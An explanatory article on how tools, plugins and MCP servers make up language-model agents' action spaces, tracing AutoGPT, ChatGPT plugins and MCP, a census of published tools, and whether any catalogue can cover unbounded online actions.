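# Plugins and Tools as the Action Space of Language-Model Agents, and Whether Self-Written Code Can Cover Unbounded Online Actions

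## What is an agent's action space, and how does a tool call become an action?

A language model produces text, so it can write an email but cannot send it on its own. To let it act, developers wrap the model in a program that reads its output, carries out any action it requests and returns the result as more text. A language model that runs in this loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, is an agent. Its action space is the set of actions it can take at a given step.

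Tools make up that space. A tool is a function that the agent can call, and the developer gives the model its name, description and arguments. One tool might search the web and another might send email. Since 2023, developers have widened agents' action spaces with plugins, which are packages that let third parties add tools. But nobody has a complete list of the many things people do online. One proposal from 2023 was that agents would eventually have to write their own code for the cases that no tool covers.

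### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the design as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answers, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop for developers. The harness sends the model the user's message and definitions of the available tools. The model replies with text, one or more requests to use a tool, or both. If there is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and its result to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request or something else stops the loop, such as a length limit. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle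 at the centre of Codex, the company's coding agent. A single turn of conversation with Codex can include many rounds of tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." A model can describe any action, but the description has an effect only if the harness has code to carry it out. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so several rounds of tool calls can pass before the developer's program receives a reply. Even then, the tools run as ordinary software that somebody had to write or install.

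### The formal model

Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions over several steps while seeing only part of the situation. *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) writes it as a tuple (U, A, S, O, T, Z). For an agent that handles email, the parts are as follows.

- U is the set of tasks. One task u might be to ask Ana to move Thursday's lunch to one o'clock.
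- S is the set of states the environment can be in. A state includes the contents of the mailbox, whether the login is still valid, and whether Ana's address still works.
- A is the set of actions, which here means the tools.
- O is the set of observations. For a language-model agent an observation is whatever text or image the harness adds to the conversation after an action.
- T: S × A → P(S) is the transition function. Given a state and an action, it assigns a probability to each possible next state.
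- Z: S × A → P(O) is the observation function, which assigns a probability to each thing the agent might see afterwards.

The agent starts in a state s₀. At each step t it chooses an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ drawn from T(sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁ drawn from Z(sₜ₊₁, aₜ). The process stops when it reaches a state that satisfies the task. Textbook versions of the model also include a reward for each step, which Nguyen and colleagues leave out.

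The tuple describes the agent's surroundings and its options, and the language model chooses among those options. In *DynaSaur*, the model produces a thought and an action together, given the task, the tools in the prompt and the history of earlier thoughts, actions and observations. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, split the choice into two stages. The model first generates reasoning from its memory and the latest observation, then selects an action based on that reasoning.

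Because the environment is partially observable, the agent never sees the state itself. If Ana changed jobs last month, the mail server may still accept the message, and the agent will read the same confirmation as if Ana had received it.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, most existing work takes A to be a finite set of predefined actions, A = {a₁, …, aₙ}. This suits the simulated shops and websites in which researchers often test agents, because those environments accept only a small number of actions. Elsewhere, it limits the agent to actions that a person has thought of and implemented in advance.

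### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants an agent to send email. The first job is to define the tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* asks for a name, a plain-text description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool expects. An email tool in this format could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends a plain-text email from the user's own account. Use it only when the user has asked for a message to go out. It cannot attach files. It returns a confirmation once the mail server accepts the message.",
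  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Address of the recipient"},
      "subject": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The definition then becomes part of the prompt. Anthropic's software builds a system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, and puts the definitions in it after a sentence telling the model that it has tools available. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company also puts the definitions in the system message, in a syntax it has trained its models on, and they use up part of the model's limited context.

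The model receives the tool's definition and, later, the result, but not the code behind the tool. This is why Anthropic calls a detailed description "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. If the description above did not mention attachments, the model could only guess whether the tool handled them.

Now the user asks the agent to move lunch with Ana. The model generates this:

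```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_17",
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": {
    "to": "ana@bakery.example",
    "subject": "Lunch on Thursday",
    "body": "Could we meet at one instead of twelve?"
  }
}
```

So far nothing has happened outside the conversation. The call is text that the model produced the same way it produces a sentence. The harness next parses out the name and arguments and looks for a matching function. OpenAI's sample code for this step has one branch for a weather function, one for a function called `send_email`, and an error for every other name. Here the name matches, so the harness passes the three strings to the function. The function contacts the mail server, and the call becomes an action when the message leaves the user's account.

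The result travels back as text too. The function might return the string "Accepted for delivery", which the harness adds to the conversation with the label `call_17`, so that the model can match the result to the request. The model reads it and either calls another tool or tells the user that the message has gone. Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, compress the round trip into one line:

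F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α)))

Here α is the text of the call, R parses it into values a program can use, A is the program function (not the action set of the formal model), and R⁻¹ turns the return value back into text.

Errors come back by the same route. If the mail server is down, the harness returns the error message, flagged as a failure, and the model decides what to do next. If the model leaves out a required argument, the harness can report the omission, and Claude, Anthropic's model, will typically try two or three corrected calls before giving up, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. OpenAI offers a "strict" setting, which guarantees that the arguments fit the schema but not that their contents are correct. A strict call to `send_email` will always contain a recipient, a subject and a body, all of them strings, but the model may have made up the recipient's address.

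### A finite menu with unlimited arguments

The set A = {a₁, …, aₙ} is finite if its members are tools. If its members are completed calls, with every argument filled in, almost any agent has a practically endless number of actions. A 100-character message that uses only the 26 letters and the space can take 27¹⁰⁰ forms, or roughly 10¹⁴³, and the agent could send each of them to any address. Some arguments allow far fewer values. In Anthropic's standard example, a weather tool, the temperature unit must be celsius or fahrenheit, while the location can be any string.

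Those 10¹⁴³ calls are all the same kind of action, because each one sends an email. An agent can't use them to accept a calendar invitation, cancel a subscription or recall a sent message. The developer's function determines the kind of action, and the arguments supply the details. When people complain that an agent has too few actions, they nearly always mean too few kinds of action.

A typed tool such as `send_email` has a fixed name and a declared format for its arguments. A shell, the program through which users type commands to an operating system, can also be a tool. It is listed the same way as a search tool, with one name and one string, but the harness runs that string as a command. OpenAI's documentation has a similar example, `code_exec`, which takes free text and is described as "Executes arbitrary Python code." With a tool like this, the argument determines what kind of action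 the agent takes, within the limits set by the machine, its network connection and its stored passwords. An agent with one such tool may be able to do more than an agent with fifty typed tools, so the number of tools is a poor measure of an action space.

### How AutoGPT and LangChain defined actions in 2023

The first widely known agents of this kind already had both sorts of tool. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. OpenAI's models had no built-in way to call tools until 13 June, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Function calling*, so AutoGPT handled tool calls entirely through the prompt.

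The prompt in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy made on 18 April, contains 19 numbered commands. Each has a name and arguments. For example, `write_to_file` takes a file and a text. Other commands search Google, browse a website, generate an image, start a helper agent or do nothing. The prompt has the rule "Exclusively use the commands listed in double quotes" and requires the reply to contain a block of "thoughts", with a plan and some self-criticism, followed by a single command with its arguments. AutoGPT parsed the reply, ran the command and put the outcome into the next prompt. These are the same parts as in the email example, but the model had no special training for the format and nothing forced its output to follow it.

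The goals in that copy of the prompt were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account and develop several businesses, but none of its 19 commands posts a tweet. Another copy, in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, has 20 commands. It includes `send_tweet` but lacks the April list's shell command. So whether AutoGPT had a ready-made way to tweet depended on the version. With the April list, which had commands to run Python files and shell commands, the agent could in principle have written and run a Python program to post the tweet, provided it had the account's credentials.

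The forum post also gives a small example of a model writing code when it had no suitable command. The post's writer ran the prompt by hand through GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. The model had to choose among eight story ideas, but there was no command for making a choice. It wrote a Python program that looped over the ideas and their ratings and kept the best one, then submitted the program to `evaluate_code`. That command passed the code to another model call, which could only predict the output, not run the program. The writer solved the problem by adding a new command, `make_choice`.

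LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, let developers choose an agent's tools. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023) describes a tool in LangChain as anything that takes a string as input and outputs a string, including another agent. Developers could supply any number of tools, and the standard agent picked among them "based solely on the tool's description", according to LangChain's *Agents*. In LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times*, the developer gives the agent five tools: a web search, a file writer, a file reader, a tool for processing tables and a tool for querying a website. A sixth tool, which lets the agent ask a human for help, is in the code but switched off, so an agent built from the code as it stands has no command for asking for help.

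AutoGPT came with a default list of tools, and LangChain left developers to write their own. In both cases, a person chose the tools before the agent saw its task. AutoGPT's maintainers soon found that many contributors wanted to add commands. They stopped accepting non-essential ones into the main program and told contributors to write plugins instead, according to Auto-GPT's *PULL REQUEST TEMPLATE*.

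### The claim that agents must write their own code

In 2023, Dan Chen of the venture capital firm Sequoia spent an afternoon reading the code of several popular agents and wrote up his impressions in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*. He describes plugins and LangChain tools as extensions to a "finite set of actions". A Twitter integration, for example, lets an agent read and post tweets, and a payments integration might get it through a checkout page. But Chen considered the actions a user can take on the internet "near infinite". He concluded that the long-term solution was for agents to "reliably write their own procedural code", or step-by-step programs, whenever they met a case nobody had foreseen. He thought this would need "a step function improvement in models", meaning a sudden large jump rather than the usual gradual progress.

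The essay contains no experiments or success rates. Chen asserts that online actions are nearly infinite without arguing for it or saying what he counts as an action. If he meant completed calls, the claim would be true but uninteresting, since one email tool already allows more calls than anyone could list. He must have meant kinds of action, and it is harder to tell whether any catalogue could cover all of those.

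Chen gives two examples of agents going wrong. In one, an agent tries to open a tweet and receives the error "403: Unauthorized", which means the web server refused access. The agent gets stuck because it lacks the knowledge that Twitter might respond differently to a logged-in user. In the other, an agent planning a birthday party for the user's daughter tries to look up the girl's interests by calling `read_file` with the file name `daughter_preferences.txt`, but no such file exists.

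Neither agent lacked a tool, since the first could request the tweet and the second had a command for reading files. They were wrong about the hidden state of the environment, the first about whether the session was logged in and the second about which files were on the disk. A longer menu of tools would not have helped the party planner, and neither would the strict setting that OpenAI offers today, which would accept the invented file name because it is a valid string. The ability to write code would not obviously have helped either agent, because a program also fails if it opens a missing file or requests the tweet without logging in. The examples are good evidence that the agents of 2023 were unreliable, but we can learn little from them about whether the menu was too short.

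Chen noted that AutoGPT's default actions already let it read, write and execute arbitrary files, which in the best case would make agents "truly autonomous and self-improving". In practice, he found that this got agents stuck more often than it produced anything new that worked. He suggested removing some of AutoGPT's more powerful commands until the models got better. The important word in his proposal is therefore "reliably". In April 2023, giving an agent an open-ended action space took one line in a list of commands, but getting correct actions out of it required better models.

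The following year, Nguyen and colleagues formalized the open-ended version by replacing the fixed set A with a potentially infinite set A*, which contains every action the agent could propose. They represent each action as a Python function that the agent writes.

Chen did not expect developers to wait for that. He also proposed testing which subsets of commands gave the best results, and letting agents change their set of actions partway through a task, for instance after getting stuck in a loop. But the step he called "immediately achievable" was to keep adding plugins, which developers were already writing in large numbers for AutoGPT and LangChain.

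## How do plugins and tool servers add to what an agent can do?

Chen reported in his essay that the number of approved AutoGPT plugins had grown from 2 to almost 20 in two weeks, with additions for Telegram, Wikipedia and cryptocurrency. He thought each working plugin brought an agent a little closer to doing what a person can do online.

With a calendar plugin, for example, the email agent could move the lunch entry as well as write to Ana, without the model being retrained. Developers have tried several plugin designs, which differ mainly in where the code runs and which agents can use the plugin.

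### From AutoGPT plugins to app directories

An AutoGPT plugin was a Python package that the user downloaded into a folder and approved in a settings file. At startup, the plugin could add commands to the numbered list in the prompt. Anyone who knew Python could give AutoGPT a new action without waiting for its maintainers. But the code was written for AutoGPT and ran inside it, so another agent could use the same action only if somebody rewrote the plugin.

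OpenAI had announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, a week before AutoGPT came out. For these plugins, the developer kept the code on a web server and published a description of its API, the set of requests that the server accepts from other programs. Users chose plugins from a store inside ChatGPT, and ChatGPT then sent requests to the developer's server. Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable were among the first companies to offer their services this way, and users didn't have to install any software.

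The store lasted about a year. OpenAI stopped new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024, ended the existing ones on 9 April, and directed users to custom GPTs instead. Demand seems to have been weak well before that. Raza Habib of the startup Humanloop met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023. Habib reported that Altman saw little sign of demand for any plugin except web browsing, and that Altman thought companies really wanted to add ChatGPT to their own apps, even though they believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT.

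A custom GPT, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, files and tools. Its maker can give it "actions", which use the same sort of API description as plugins did. The main change from plugins was that the maker chose the tools in advance and could write instructions for using them together, so users no longer had to assemble a set. SkillsIndex, a directory of agent tools, listed 1,818 GPT actions in February 2026 and describes them as the successor to plugins.

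In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent find and call tools offered by an outside program, called an MCP server. Any agent that supports the standard can use the server. OpenAI also uses MCP to connect its ChatGPT apps, announced in October 2025, to outside services, and it opened a directory of these apps that December. Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Some of these servers also supply a small interface, such as a form or a chart, that appears in the conversation and lets the user work with the service directly.

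| Design | Where the code runs | Who chooses the tools | Which agents can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT plugin, 2023 | The user's machine, inside AutoGPT | The user | AutoGPT |
| ChatGPT plugin, 2023–24 | The developer's web server | The user | ChatGPT |
| GPT action, from 2023 | The developer's web server | The maker of the GPT | That GPT |
| MCP server, from 2024 | The user's machine or a remote one | The user or an administrator | Any agent that supports MCP |

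### How an agent finds and calls a tool over MCP

The overview in the Model Context Protocol documentation describes three participants: the host, the server, and the client. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop, and it contains the harness. The server is the program that offers the tools. The host creates a separate client for each server to handle the connection. A server may run on the user's own computer, as a server for local files usually does.

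Suppose the user wants the agent to move Thursday's lunch in the calendar as well as email Ana about it.

**Granting access.** The user adds the calendar company's server to the host. A browser window opens, and the user logs in to their account with the company and agrees to let the host use the calendar. The model never sees the password. The company issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to later requests. This procedure follows OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons. The token carries scopes, which define what its holder may do, such as reading the calendar or changing it.

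**Listing the tools.** The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool, much like the one for `send_email`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this step, the list may depend on the token's scopes. If the user granted only read access, the agent might therefore not get the `move_event` tool, even though the server has it.

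The host gathers the tools from all its servers and gives their definitions to the model. If two servers both have a tool named `search`, the host can add the server's name to each so that the model can tell them apart. Every definition takes up context, so some hosts load tools only when a task needs them.

**Calling a tool.** The model writes a tool request just as it did for the email. The host works out which server the tool belongs to, and the client sends this message:

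```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_event",
    "arguments": {
      "event_id": "lunch-with-ana",
      "new_start": "2026-12-10T13:00"
    }
  }
}
```

A real message also includes the protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities. The server checks the arguments, changes the calendar through the company's API and returns a result. The host then adds the result to the conversation.

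**Handling problems.** If the model requests a date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag, and the model can correct the call as it would with the email tool. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a different kind of error, which is harder for a model to recover from, according to the specification. The server can also ask for more input. If there are two lunches on Thursday, it can send back a question for the user, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

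An agent's set of tools can change while the agent is running. When a server's tools change, it can notify a client that has asked for such messages, and the client then requests the list again. Chen wanted agents to be able to change their own set of actions partway through a task. With MCP, a server's owner can change it for them without updating the agent.

The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the host show the arguments and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. It uses "should" for these recommendations, rather than the "must" that marks a requirement in technical standards, so a host can follow MCP correctly without ever asking the user. Companies can also authorize the server itself instead of asking each user to do so. Anthropic lets an administrator authorize a server once for a whole organization, and employees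 find it connected when they first log in.

### Why a shared standard needs fewer adapters

Before MCP, a calendar company that wanted to reach five agents had to write five integrations, one in each agent's format. Connecting each of M agents to each of N services this way takes M × N adapters. With a shared standard such as MCP, each agent needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of M + N components.

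With 5 agents and 200 services, a shared standard reduces the number of adapters from 1,000 to 205. Adding a sixth agent would take one more adapter with the standard, instead of 200.

The difference between the two totals is

MN − (M + N) = (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1

With only one agent, the right-hand side is −1, so a standard requires one more adapter than connecting directly. With 2 agents and 2 services, it saves no adapters. The advantage grows with the number of agents people want to connect, which helps explain why a developer writing only for ChatGPT in 2023 had little use for a standard.

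The formula leaves out the work of writing the code behind each of the N servers, and a service that nobody has written a server for is as unreachable as before. Developers may also have to submit the same server to several directories and update it when the specification changes. The standard removes duplicated work but adds a new kind of action only when someone writes a new tool.

### The specification, its governance and its registry

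The current MCP specification, the fifth, dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change is that MCP no longer relies on sessions. In earlier versions, the client and server began with a handshake, and the server might then have to store information about the connection. Now each request contains everything needed to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them.

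A tool can still keep track of something between calls, but it has to give the model an identifier to pass back. The specification gives the example of a shopping server whose `create_basket` tool returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. To add an item, the model includes that identifier in its next call. If the model copies the identifier incorrectly, the server won't find the basket.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits developers use to build clients and servers. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the number is a better measure of how common MCP is in software projects than of how many people use it. The same release introduced a rule that a feature must keep working for at least twelve months after the project marks it for removal.

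Anthropic no longer owns MCP. In July 2025 the maintainers introduced a formal process for proposing changes, and in December Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supported the move. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that eight companies each paid $350,000 for top-tier membership, which brings influence over the foundation's budget and direction.

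Technical decisions remain with the maintainers, who hold their positions as individuals. The Model Context Protocol governance proposal gives preventing "capture by any single organization" as one reason for this, but Anthropic employs both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, who helped invent the protocol, and Den Delimarsky. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky as a lead maintainer in April. Progress can be slow because the full group of core maintainers must review every proposal. The Model Context Protocol roadmap calls this a bottleneck and proposes letting specialist groups accept some changes themselves.

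The official registry is less mature than the protocol. It opened as a preview in September 2025 and was still one in July 2026. It stores information about public servers, such as their names and where to find them, and maintainers can remove entries that contain spam or malicious code. It listed 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026, according to the news site gentic.news. GitHub, the Claude apps and others keep their own directories, so an agent has no single complete list to consult.

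A listing doesn't guarantee a working tool either. API Evangelist's *The Model Context Protocol Standard* (2026), a report by an industry analyst, found that of 3,060 providers with some kind of MCP material, only 672 had published a server others could reach. The median server had 11 tools and the largest had 588.

### A census of 177,436 tools

The most detailed picture of what these servers let agents do comes from *How are AI agents used?* by Merlin Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned an MCP server and had at least one star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark, and added entries from Smithery, a large MCP registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates and projects without stars, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify real servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers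 with 177,436 tools.

The same model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items independently, and they agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

Stein found about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Monthly server downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same period. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up another 18%, but their servers received 5% of downloads.

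Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's own summary of the paper, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 24% as the starting point. Neither document explains the difference. Many of the summary's other figures also differ slightly from the paper's, and several of its trends stop in January 2026, so it probably used an earlier version of the data.

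The download figures probably overrepresent programmers. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and those records count installations, so they leave out most remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. On Smithery, which also counts use of remote servers, IT tools had about 80% of use, compared with 90% in the download figures.

Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. For example, installing a browser server with 20 tools, 15 of which click, type or otherwise act, adds 15 action uses and 5 other uses to the total, even if the agent only reads web pages. The 65% is therefore a better measure of agents' action space than of their behaviour.

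General-purpose tools work in open environments, for example by controlling a browser or running any command. They make up only 14% of published tools, but their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and nearly all those downloads were of servers that could take actions. Stein attributes most of the rise in action tools to browser and computer control. Although developers published thousands of narrow tools for particular services, much of the growth in use went to a few general-purpose tools, which can reach services that have no tool of their own.

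Narrow tools still matter, partly because outsiders can build them before the large companies do. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub on 5 December 2024, within weeks of MCP's release. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

Some narrow tools carry much more risk than a calendar. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The institute's summary gives 46, rising to more than 1,200 by January 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where mistaken transfers often can't be reversed. But the 34-fold growth in payment servers is close to the 36-fold growth in tools overall, so it doesn't show that developers turned towards payments in particular. Stein also plotted the number of action tools for each occupation against how consequential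 its decisions are, and several financial occupations had far more tools than the overall trend predicted. That trend was weak, explaining only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

### Servers that AI helped to write

Chen expected agents to write code for cases that no plugin covered. By 2026, AI was helping to write many of the plugins themselves. Stein searched each project's history for signs of AI help, such as a coding agent credited as co-author, a coding agent's settings file, or a change submitted from a known AI account. He counted only signs from the project's first month, to capture help with the original work.

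By this measure, AI assistance appeared in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The institute's summary gives 55% for January 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for more than two thirds of the AI-assisted servers.

The method can overcount or undercount AI-assisted servers. A single settings file is enough to label a server as AI-assisted, even if people wrote nearly all its code, while a developer who copies code from a chatbot leaves no trace. Stein compared his method with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 197 projects. Pangram flagged the documentation of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method had labeled only 24 of those as AI-assisted. Pangram examined the documentation and Stein examined the record of changes to the code, so their results could differ without either being wrong.

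Even a perfect count would not show how often agents extend their own abilities. In a typical case, a developer decides that a tool is worth having, asks a coding agent to help write it, and publishes the result for other agents to use. AI assistance makes this less work, so people can build tools for smaller groups of users, but someone still has to foresee the need. Chen's agents would instead write what they needed during a task.

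Stein points out that the second process could shrink the public catalogue. If agents can reliably write a tool when they need one, fewer people will publish tools. A census like his would then miss a growing part of what agents can do.

### Did the largest catalogue become a moat?

Chen suggested that plugins could give a company a moat, an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. He compared it to a blockchain, where participants build on the longest chain. Developers would write plugins for the agent that already had the most plugins, users would follow, and its lead would grow.

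This was plausible in 2023 because a new agent needed 200 new adapters to match a rival's 200 plugins, and the developers of those plugins had little reason to write adapters for an agent without users. But neither of the early catalogues protected its owner. OpenAI closed its plugin store within a year, despite having by far the best-known chatbot. If Altman was right that few users wanted the plugins, the store failed at an earlier stage than Chen's argument considers.

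MCP then removed most of the barrier, because a new agent now needs only one client to reach every public server whose terms allow it. Stein notes that most large agent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, support the protocol, so a developer who writes a server for Claude's users can reuse most of that work for ChatGPT's. Zapier, a company that connects business software, offers a catalogue of 30,000 tools over MCP, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. In 2023 a catalogue of that size would have been a good reason to choose one agent over another, but Zapier now sells it to users of every agent that supports MCP.

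Chen was right about the incentive, though, and developers did gather around the most complete ecosystem. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers after one year. Competitors share the protocol behind that ecosystem, so its growth didn't lock users into one company's agent.

Companies that run popular agents still have some advantages. Claude's directory lists roughly a tenth as many servers as Anthropic's count of public servers, and most users will probably choose from the directory, so Anthropic has considerable influence over which servers they use. Anthropic also shows developers listed in the directory how their servers perform across its products. A rival can connect to the same servers but can't offer those developers the same audience.

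The owners of the services may be in an even stronger position. Stein identified a group of official servers from registered companies, including PayPal, Stripe and GitHub, that provided only 5% of the tools but received 58% of the downloads. Anyone can write another server for PayPal, but PayPal controls the accounts and decides which requests its API accepts.

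## Why can no catalogue of tools list every online action?

A catalogue of tools is a finite list that people wrote before the agent saw its task. Online actions are unbounded in at least four ways: tools accept free text, agents can chain tools into sequences of any length, the effect of an action depends on the state of the world, and services appear or change after the catalogue is written. Free text and sequences account for the largest number of possible actions, but a finite catalogue can mostly cover them. The catalogue stays incomplete mainly because services keep changing and because many kinds of task are too rare for anyone to write a tool for them.

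### Four senses of "unbounded"

Researchers met the free-text problem years ago in text-adventure games, where the player types commands such as "open mailbox". *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* (2020) calculates that Zork, which recognizes 697 words and allows commands of up to five words, has 697⁵, or about 1.64 × 10¹⁴, possible actions at every step. If nothing limits the length or meaning of a command, *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) calls the result an "unbounded action space".

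One remedy was to give the game-playing agent templates with blanks for the objects. Zork has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, which allow about 1.15 × 10⁸ actions, over a million times fewer than without templates. A typed tool such as `send_email` works in much the same way, since free text in its fields adds possible calls without adding entries to the catalogue.

Sequences produce even larger numbers. An agent that takes 20 steps and can choose any of 50 tools at each step has 50²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10³³, possible sequences of tools, not counting the arguments. Nobody has to list these sequences, because the agent chooses from the same 50 tools each time. The number only becomes a problem for developers who want one tool for each complete workflow, because they would never finish writing them. They might write one tool that moves a lunch and tells the guest, another that also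 rebooks the restaurant, and another for guests who prefer a phone call.

An action's effects also depend on the state of the world. A call to `move_event` may move the lunch to a free hour, create a clash with another meeting, or send Ana an automatic notice that the user didn't want. The transition function in the formal model therefore takes both a state and an action. If 30 yes-or-no facts about the world matter, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible states, and each of the 50 tools could behave differently in each one, which is too many outcomes for any description to list. The catalogue can still list the tool, but the agent has to find out which state the world is in. Chen's agent lacked this kind of information when it failed to open a tweet because it wasn't logged in.

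New services leave gaps in the catalogue. If a restaurant opens its own booking site tomorrow, today's catalogue won't have a tool for it. Existing tools can also stop working when a service changes. For example, if 2% of tools broke each month and nobody repaired them, about 78% would still work after a year.

Even lists of existing tools are incomplete. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) compares a new collection of MCP servers with MCPZoo, previously the largest, which has 56,053 servers. The new collection has roughly 66,000 servers that MCPZoo lacks, but it is missing 15% of MCPZoo's. Some of the difference probably comes from where each team searched, since neither had a complete list to start from.

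### Diminishing returns

A service may go years without a tool because few people would use one. A short calculation shows how much work it could take to cover rare requests. It is only illustrative, because no one knows how popular each kind of online task is.

Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and their popularity follows Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. This means that the second most common kind comes up half as often as the commonest, the third comes up a third as often, and so on. If each kind needs one tool, then tools for the commonest K kinds cover this share of requests:

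C(K) = H(K) / H(1,000,000), where H(K) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

H(1,000) is about 7.49 and H(1,000,000) is about 14.39, so the first 1,000 tools cover 52% of requests.

| Number of tools | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each row has ten times as many tools as the row above and covers another 16 percentage points of requests. The first tool handles about 7% of all requests, while the 100,000th handles about one in 1.4 million and may take just as long to write.

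The result depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.5, the first 1,000 tools would cover only 3% of requests. If it were 1.5, so that popularity fell off faster, they would cover about 98%, even with infinitely many kinds of task. With an exponent of 1, coverage keeps falling as the number of kinds grows, and with a billion kinds it would be 35%. We therefore can't tell from Chen's phrase "near infinite" whether a catalogue could be good enough.

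Text games offer a real distribution of actions for comparison. *NAIL* (Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues, 2019) extracted 20,263 actions from human-written walkthroughs for 188 games. Over 90% of the actions were one or two words long. These short actions used 530 different verbs, but the 100 most common verbs accounted for 95% of these actions. Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 would predict only 76%.

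If demand for online services is this concentrated, a modest catalogue could cover much of it. But an agent can get stuck for lack of one rare tool, just as a player who lacks one rare verb may be unable to finish a game. If a catalogue covers 84% of the things agents need to do, and a task involves five unrelated ones, the catalogue will cover all five only about 42% of the time.

### Earlier work on very large action sets

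Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using rewards. Researchers in the field worked on choosing from very long lists of actions before language-model agents existed. Many of their methods scored every available action before picking one, so each decision took longer as the list grew.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes a method called Wolpertinger that scores only a few of the possible actions. It represents every action as a point in a mathematical space, ideally with similar actions close together. One neural network proposes a point in that space. The program then finds the k nearest actions, and a second network estimates the long-term reward of each and picks the best.

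They tested the method with up to about a million actions. In one test, the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding puddles. Each action was a plan of 20 moves, each a step right or down, so there were 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans. The agent found near-optimal routes even when it considered only the nearest plan.

In a simulated recommendation system with 13,138 items, the agent learned nothing useful when it considered only the single nearest item. But considering 5% or 10% of the items worked about as well as considering all of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also showed mathematically that, under simple assumptions, each additional candidate improves the expected choice by less and less.

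This research continues, and *Breaking the Grid* (2026) still compares against Wolpertinger. These methods make it practical to choose from a million actions, but somebody has to list the actions first and give each one a position. They therefore work well for a shop's stock but poorly for services that don't exist yet.

### Can a few primitive actions replace the list?

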